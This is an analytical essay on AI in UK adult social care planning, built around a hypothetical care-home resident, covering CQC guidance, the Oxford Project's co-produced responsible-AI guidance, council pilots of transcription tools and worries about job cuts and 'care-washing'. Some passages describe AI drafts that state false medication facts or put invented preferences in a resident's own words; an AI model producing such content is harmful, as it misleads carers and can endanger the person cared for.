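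The CQC's *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* covers several problems that Green and others had raised. It warns that AI can present false information as fact, make care less personal and cause staff to lose skills. It also says that staff may lack the training to check what AI produces, and that human oversight can add to their workload. This is franker about human review than the instruction to check for accuracy, but providers still have to decide for themselves how much checking is enough.

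Inspections may help to expose generic plans. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the CQC has been testing a lighter assessment for some adult social care services since June 2026. It concentrates on people's experiences and on watching care, with a targeted review of records. An inspector who sees a carer address Mrs Nowak in hurried English, and then hears from her daughter that Mrs Nowak understands Polish better, would have good reason to question the plan, however well it reads.

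### Compared with plans that staff write

One objection is that it is unfair to judge AI drafts against a perfect plan if the alternative is a plan that staff write in a rush. Staff copy paragraphs from one resident's plan into another's, leave old information in place and write "assist with personal care" because the shift is nearly over. A tired worker could easily have produced every fault in Mrs Nowak's draft except perhaps the metformin, though people also write down the wrong medicine.

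AI may also be good at finding details that practitioners miss. Rickman points out that electronic care records can span decades, that no practitioner can read everything, and that people have come to avoidable harm because workers did not know important details in their files. The same paper cites research in which language models summarised healthcare records accurately and outperformed humans. In November 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care listed searching complex case histories and identifying gaps in support among the uses of AI.

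A provider could therefore reverse the usual order by having a worker who knows Mrs Nowak write the plan and care-planning software check it against her record. The software could flag that the plan doesn't mention Polish or insulin. This would use the model for a task it does well and leave the thinking to the worker, which should reduce the risk of deskilling. The software would miss anything nobody had recorded, and it could raise so many trivial queries that staff stopped reading them.

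Current evaluations do not show whether either arrangement is better than ordinary practice. Eichler (2026), in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*, reports that assessments of transcription tools have focused more on efficiency than on outcomes for people. A fairer test would assign residents at random to a plan that staff write alone, a plan that AI drafts and staff review, or a plan that staff write and AI checks for gaps. In all three groups, the same records would be available and staff could talk to the resident.

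Assessors who did not know how each plan was produced would then compare it with the full record and with what the resident and family said. They would count dangerous omissions, false statements and passages that could apply to anybody. The researchers would record the total time, including checking. They should also plant known errors in some of the AI drafts before review, and correct any the reviewers missed before a plan was used. If reviewed drafts had fewer serious faults than staff's own plans and took the same total time, the objection would be largely right. If reviewers missed most of the planted errors, a signature on an AI-written plan would offer much less protection than is assumed in the guidance.

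## Agreeing the plan with the person: dignity, choice and human contact

Suppose a manager has now corrected Mrs Nowak's draft. The plan lists insulin instead of metformin and records that she speaks Polish. The worker used an account that the care home had approved, with a proper contract behind it. But staff wrote the plan in the office from her file, and nobody has talked to her about it. One entry reads:

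> **Personal care:** Mrs Nowak is non-compliant with washing in the morning. One carer to wash her at 7pm. She can wash her own face and arms if handed a flannel.

All of this could be accurate and still wrong her.

### What the entry gets wrong

Dignity concerns how staff regard and treat Mrs Nowak. Calling her "non-compliant" treats an old habit as bad behaviour. She would probably object to the word, and a new carer who reads it may arrive expecting a struggle. Green says in the University of Oxford profile that help with a shower can leave someone comfortable or ashamed. Mrs Nowak may feel ashamed if a carer undresses her in silence, and at ease if the same carer explains what comes next and keeps a towel round her shoulders. Although no plan can make a carer kind, a carer who has never met her can learn from it what embarrasses her.

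Choice is about who makes the decisions in the plan. Mrs Nowak prefers to wash in the evening, but somebody else chose seven o'clock, when her daughter rings. Nobody asked her whether she minds a man helping her. Even a very politely worded plan could still make these decisions for her.

She loses human contact if the document replaces the conversation. A carer who sat down with her might learn that she worked in a bakery for thirty years and washed the flour off every night. The carer would then know why the evening matters, and they would have something to talk about next time. A questionnaire on a tablet could collect all her preferences in Polish without anyone at Elm Lodge getting to know her.

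After such a conversation, the entry might read:

> **Washing:** I wash in the evening, after my daughter has rung. I do my own face and arms if you hand me the flannel. I would rather a woman helped me with the rest.

This version is better because somebody asked her. Use of the first person doesn't show that anyone did, since a chatbot can rewrite the office version that way within seconds and may make up a preference for a female carer. Attributing invented words to her is arguably worse than writing about her as a case.

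Staff wrote care plans without involving residents long before chatbots existed. Chatbots make this easier because staff can produce a finished plan without leaving the office, and a person with dementia who depends on them may nod at whatever they read out. Staff could avoid much of this by talking with the resident before drafting the plan. AI could then help Mrs Nowak take part, for example by translating the draft into Polish so that she and her daughter can correct it, although a fluent speaker should check the translation.

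### How the Oxford Project defined responsible use

Green wanted people who draw on care to help decide what responsible AI means, as well as what goes into their own plans. The Oxford Project therefore used co-production, in which these people work as equal partners with care workers, providers and technology companies. Emmer De Albuquerque Green (2026), in *Attentiveness in Long-Term Care AI*, described four phases of this work between February 2024 and March 2025.

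The first phase was the roundtable that led to the February 2024 statement. Working groups then met three to five times each, starting with members' experiences of AI at home and at work. Each group chose what to produce. Technology suppliers drafted a pledge, care workers set out demands for training, accountability and investment, and people who draw on care wrote about what mattered most to them. In the third phase, an overarching co-production group checked whether the combined document kept what the groups had contributed. Finally, more than 50 people met in person to debate and settle the definition and guidance.

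In its white paper, the Institute for Ethics in AI defines AI use as responsible if it "supports and does not undermine, harm or unfairly breach fundamental values of care". These values include human rights, independence, choice and control, dignity, equality and wellbeing. The definition applies to any use of AI in or related to someone's care, so it covers paperwork.

The word "supports" makes this stricter than a rule against harm. A tool that saved Elm Lodge money and left residents no worse off would not meet it. "Unfairly" allows some limits on these values, presumably because care sometimes has to limit one right to protect another. But the definition gives no method for weighing the values when they conflict. If Mrs Nowak wants to bathe alone and staff fear she will fall, independence and wellbeing call for different plans, and somebody still has to talk it through with her.

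The guidance turns the values into "I" statements for people who draw on care or work in it, and "we" statements for organisations. Mrs Nowak's daughter could use the "I" statements to check how the home uses AI, and the manager could ask whether the "we" statements are true of the home. Green counts eleven domains in the guidance. Donald Macaskill, chief executive of the providers' association Scottish Care and leader of one of the working groups, counts twelve in the association's *Can Ai enhance the humanness of care?* He mentions accountability, which is not on Green's list, and this may explain the difference.

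The figures for participants vary. The white paper refers to over 70 individuals and organisations, Green's 2026 account to more than 100 representatives, and the University of Oxford profile to more than 150 participants at an event in early 2025. These may all be right, since they seem to cover different things. None of the three gives the number of people who draw on care, which matters more than the total in a project built on equal partnership. But Think Local Act Personal's *Principles and priorities for the responsible use of Generative AI* (2025) shows that people who draw on care and unpaid carers co-produced a report of their own with the project.

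The project published the participants' disagreements. Some feared that organisations would claim to practise co-production while ignoring what people told them. Others doubted that providers could afford to put the principles into practice, or mistrusted the providers and policymakers who would be in charge. Technology companies admitted that commercial pressure made openness difficult. Green writes that the design of the process stopped commercial interests from dominating, but she helped host it, so an outside evaluation would be more convincing.

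The guidance is voluntary. It gained some official standing in September 2026, when the Department of Health and Social Care pointed care providers to it.

### Values before shortages

In February 2026 Green and three co-authors took the argument to a medical journal, *The Lancet Healthy Longevity*, in *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in the provision of long-term care* (Emmer De Albuquerque Green, Reinmund and colleagues, 2026). They objected to the usual way of justifying AI in care, which starts with a problem such as a staff shortage and offers automation as the solution. They argued that this overlooks the ethics and complexity of care systems, and can make care worse for the people who receive and provide it. They would start with what care is for, then ask how AI could support that. The article is a Personal View, so it relies on reasoning rather than new measurements.

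Whether a manager starts from the staff shortage or from the values of care could change which care-planning tool they buy. One tool might draft a complete plan from the resident's file and save three hours. Another might save only one hour, because it drafts the plan after a carer has talked to the resident, uses that conversation, and prints a copy in her own language for her to correct. A manager thinking first about the staff shortage will probably choose the faster tool. One who starts from the values of care will also weigh what the resident would lose without the conversation, and might still buy the faster tool, but only with a firm rule that staff hold the conversation anyway.

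As well as timing the staff during the trial, the home would ask residents whether they recognised themselves in their plans and whether they had felt able to say no.

A manager with four carers on a shift that needs six might reply that the shortage is the threat to dignity. Mrs Nowak has little dignity while she waits an hour for help to reach the toilet. This is a good objection, and the white paper partly allows for it. Under its approach, people can still identify problems and desired outcomes, provided they judge them in a wider ethical context. On that reading, a provider may start with its shortage if it then checks that the remedy does not damage the dignity that extra staff would have protected.

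### The case that AI frees time for people

The best argument for AI in care planning is that it could allow more human contact. A carer who types less can spend longer with Mrs Nowak, and one who isn't taking notes can look at her while she talks. Green accepts that AI can lift a heavy administrative burden. Macaskill hopes it will create more time for contact, but he also fears it will lead to less human care.

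The government relied on this argument when it issued its joint guidance on AI in social care on 20 November 2026. In the accompanying press release, the Department of Health and Social Care reported that a pilot in Swindon had cut social workers' administrative time by 63%, "enabling them to spend more time" caring for people. It also gave average times for assessments under the Care Act, in which a social worker finds out what support someone needs:

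| Task | Before | With AI | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment conversation | 1.5 hours | 0.5 hours | 1 hour |
| Writing it up | 4 hours | 1.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Total | 5.5 hours | 2 hours | 3.5 hours |

The saving is large, but one of the 3.5 hours comes out of the conversation itself, which the tool was supposed to protect. The 63% matches the cut in writing time alone, 2.5 hours out of 4. A social worker would have to spend one of the saved hours with people just to restore the contact lost by shortening the conversation.

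A shorter conversation may be just as good. A social worker who no longer stops to write can discuss the same things in less time, and a person who is ill or tired may be glad to finish early. But social workers may also have asked fewer follow-up questions, or the pilot cases may have been simpler than the baseline cases. The averages don't show which of these explanations is correct.

The pilot is also older than the press release might suggest, and newer tools may well save more writing time. Swindon Borough Council's *Council completes AI trial to enhance Adult Social Care services* (2024) dates the pilot to April–July 2024. Nineteen social workers and a leadership support officer used Magic Notes, a tool that records conversations and drafts assessments from them, in 184 meetings. The council put the average conversation at 35 minutes, not 30, which would reduce the total saving by five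 minutes.

Swindon does not appear to have published the full evaluation. Socitm, an association of public-sector technology professionals, describes baseline time studies and practitioner surveys in its case study *Magic Notes for adult social care*, and attributes the evaluation to the council. Beam, which makes the tool, calls the evaluation independent in *Swindon Borough Council's experience of giving time back to social workers*. It also reports that every practitioner wanted to keep the tool and that assessments reflected the client's voice more accurately. None of these accounts mentions asking clients for their views.

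The benefits to staff still matter. One dyslexic social worker told the council that the tool reduced anxiety and stopped thoughts from getting stuck. In Coram's *From Insight to Impact 2025* (2025), a senior social worker at Kingston Council describes being able to keep eye contact and listen properly, although the council wrote that case study with Beam. CIPFA's *Solihull Metropolitan Borough Council* reports less written administration and better conversations in a 12-week trial of the same tool, but cautions that it is too early to understand the full impact. If better attention is the main gain, measuring time saved will not capture it, and neither will a survey that leaves out the people social workers meet.

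All three councils were testing the tool on social workers' visits and assessments, not on providers' care plans. A social worker may meet Mrs Nowak once and must write a long document to establish what the council should fund, but her carers see her every day and need shorter instructions that they can revise. A care home could therefore save much less time than Swindon did, and it would have less reason to cover everything in one conversation.

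### Who gets the saved time

Even if AI does save time, Mrs Nowak benefits only if an employer lets staff spend that time with her. Three days before the government's press release, Eichler (2026), in *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe*, reported that Worcestershire was consulting on removing 22 full-time equivalent posts in children's and adult social care. AI would take over the administrative work, and Beam's tool might free 20% to 30% of social workers' time. The council, which faced a £98 million budget gap, described this as transforming services, not removing staff. The union Unison called the roles critical to safeguarding. If the cuts go ahead, staff may have to use some of the freed time to cover for colleagues who have gone.

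Other uses of AI save time without changing the conversation with the person. The government's release also described Hey Geraldine, an assistant at Peterborough council that answers staff questions using an experienced occupational therapist's knowledge. It had answered over 1,200 questions and saved about 15 minutes each time, or roughly 300 hours total.

In *Productivity and Responsible AI in Adult Social Care*, a paper for the Productivity Institute, a UK research organisation, Hoskins and van Ark (2025) report that productivity in publicly funded care for older adults in England fell by nearly 16% between 2010/11 and 2022/23. They argue that AI could help reverse the decline by automating notes and improving planning. Their idea of productivity includes the effect of care on people's lives, and one measure they use is based on people's answers about their dignity and their control over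 daily life. By that standard, a tool that produced more plans while residents lost control would not clearly be an improvement.

They also acknowledge that the evidence is weak, citing a review of AI in nursing care in which 83% of studies relied on data collected in laboratory conditions. They warn that scheduling software could shorten carers' journeys by sending someone a different carer every day, which would damage trust.

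Researchers at the University of Sheffield's Centre for Care are more doubtful. In Transforming Society's *AI in care* (2025), they argue that people have assumed the economic benefits of digital technology in care without demonstrating them. They also argue that care doesn't keep to a fixed schedule, and that AI may reduce it to a list of tasks that software can count. Such a list would show whether Mrs Nowak had her bath, but not whether she enjoyed it.

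The centre endorsed the Oxford statement in 2024, but its researchers also question how much the project can achieve. They suggest that ethical guidance for care providers will struggle to address the energy, water and poorly paid labour that AI uses elsewhere.

On the narrower question of time, the two positions are closer than they look. Hoskins and van Ark describe what AI could achieve if organisations and funding changed, while the Centre for Care doubts that they will. IMPACT Network's *Exploring the use of AI in Adult Social Care* (2026) notes that much of the evidence for benefits comes from small studies with links to technology developers, which is some reason for caution.

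### Replacement and the language of care

Green has consistently said that AI should not replace carers. At the launch of the care workers' statement in 2024, she said AI could benefit workers and people who use services but "cannot replace frontline carers", according to The Care Workers' Charity's *Launch of New Guidance and Statement of Expectations by Care Workers*.

By November 2025, Emmer De Albuquerque Green was warning in *How concerned should we be about 'carebots'?* that people could lose access to compassionate human support if policymakers responded to staff shortages and loneliness with technology without also investing in people. For someone living at home, that might mean one visit a day instead of two because a device is monitoring them. Care workers in the Oxford Project feared for their jobs and expected worse pay, heavier workloads and unpaid hours learning new systems.

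In *Who gets to define care in the age of AI?* (July 2026), Emmer De Albuquerque Green noted that OpenAI had recommended routes into care work for people who lose their jobs, and that Anthropic's constitution for Claude speaks of genuine care and of users' wellbeing, autonomy and dignity. She suspected "care-washing", in which a company sounds caring while it serves its own interests. She was more worried that people who accept that technology can care will gradually expect less of care, until human company seems optional. Both that article and a longer version, Emmer De Albuquerque Green, Macaskill and Steffeney's *AI companies are adopting ‘care language’*, say this matters particularly for people who draw on long-term care.

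Green's two examples do not support her case equally well. OpenAI's recommendation seems to assume that care will need more human workers. Anthropic's document describes how a chatbot should treat its users, which falls well short of claiming that it can stand in for a carer. Green gives no measurements of falling expectations, though such a gradual change would be hard to detect.

Suppose Mrs Nowak's care plan includes the entry "Emotional support: talks to the voice companion in Polish every evening." If nobody on the evening shift speaks Polish, this may be the best conversation she has all day, and it would be unkind to take it away on principle. The arrangement becomes a problem if staff treat her need for company as met and stop looking for a Polish-speaking volunteer.

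Green wants people to have access to several kinds of human and technological support, and to have a say in which they use. Her own chatbot for family carers, Dedicate, draws on the expertise of care organisations and has received funding from the UKRI Healthy Ageing Challenge. In the University of Oxford profile, she recalled a man who did not know what to do when his partner, who had dementia, refused to eat and drink. Dedicate is meant for situations like his, and in 2025 she was preparing a closed test version.

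Dedicate advises the person giving care and leaves the caring to them, which fits Green's argument. It could still give bad advice, and a husband caring alone at night has no manager to check the answer. When someone has stopped drinking, the most useful reply may be advice to ring a doctor.
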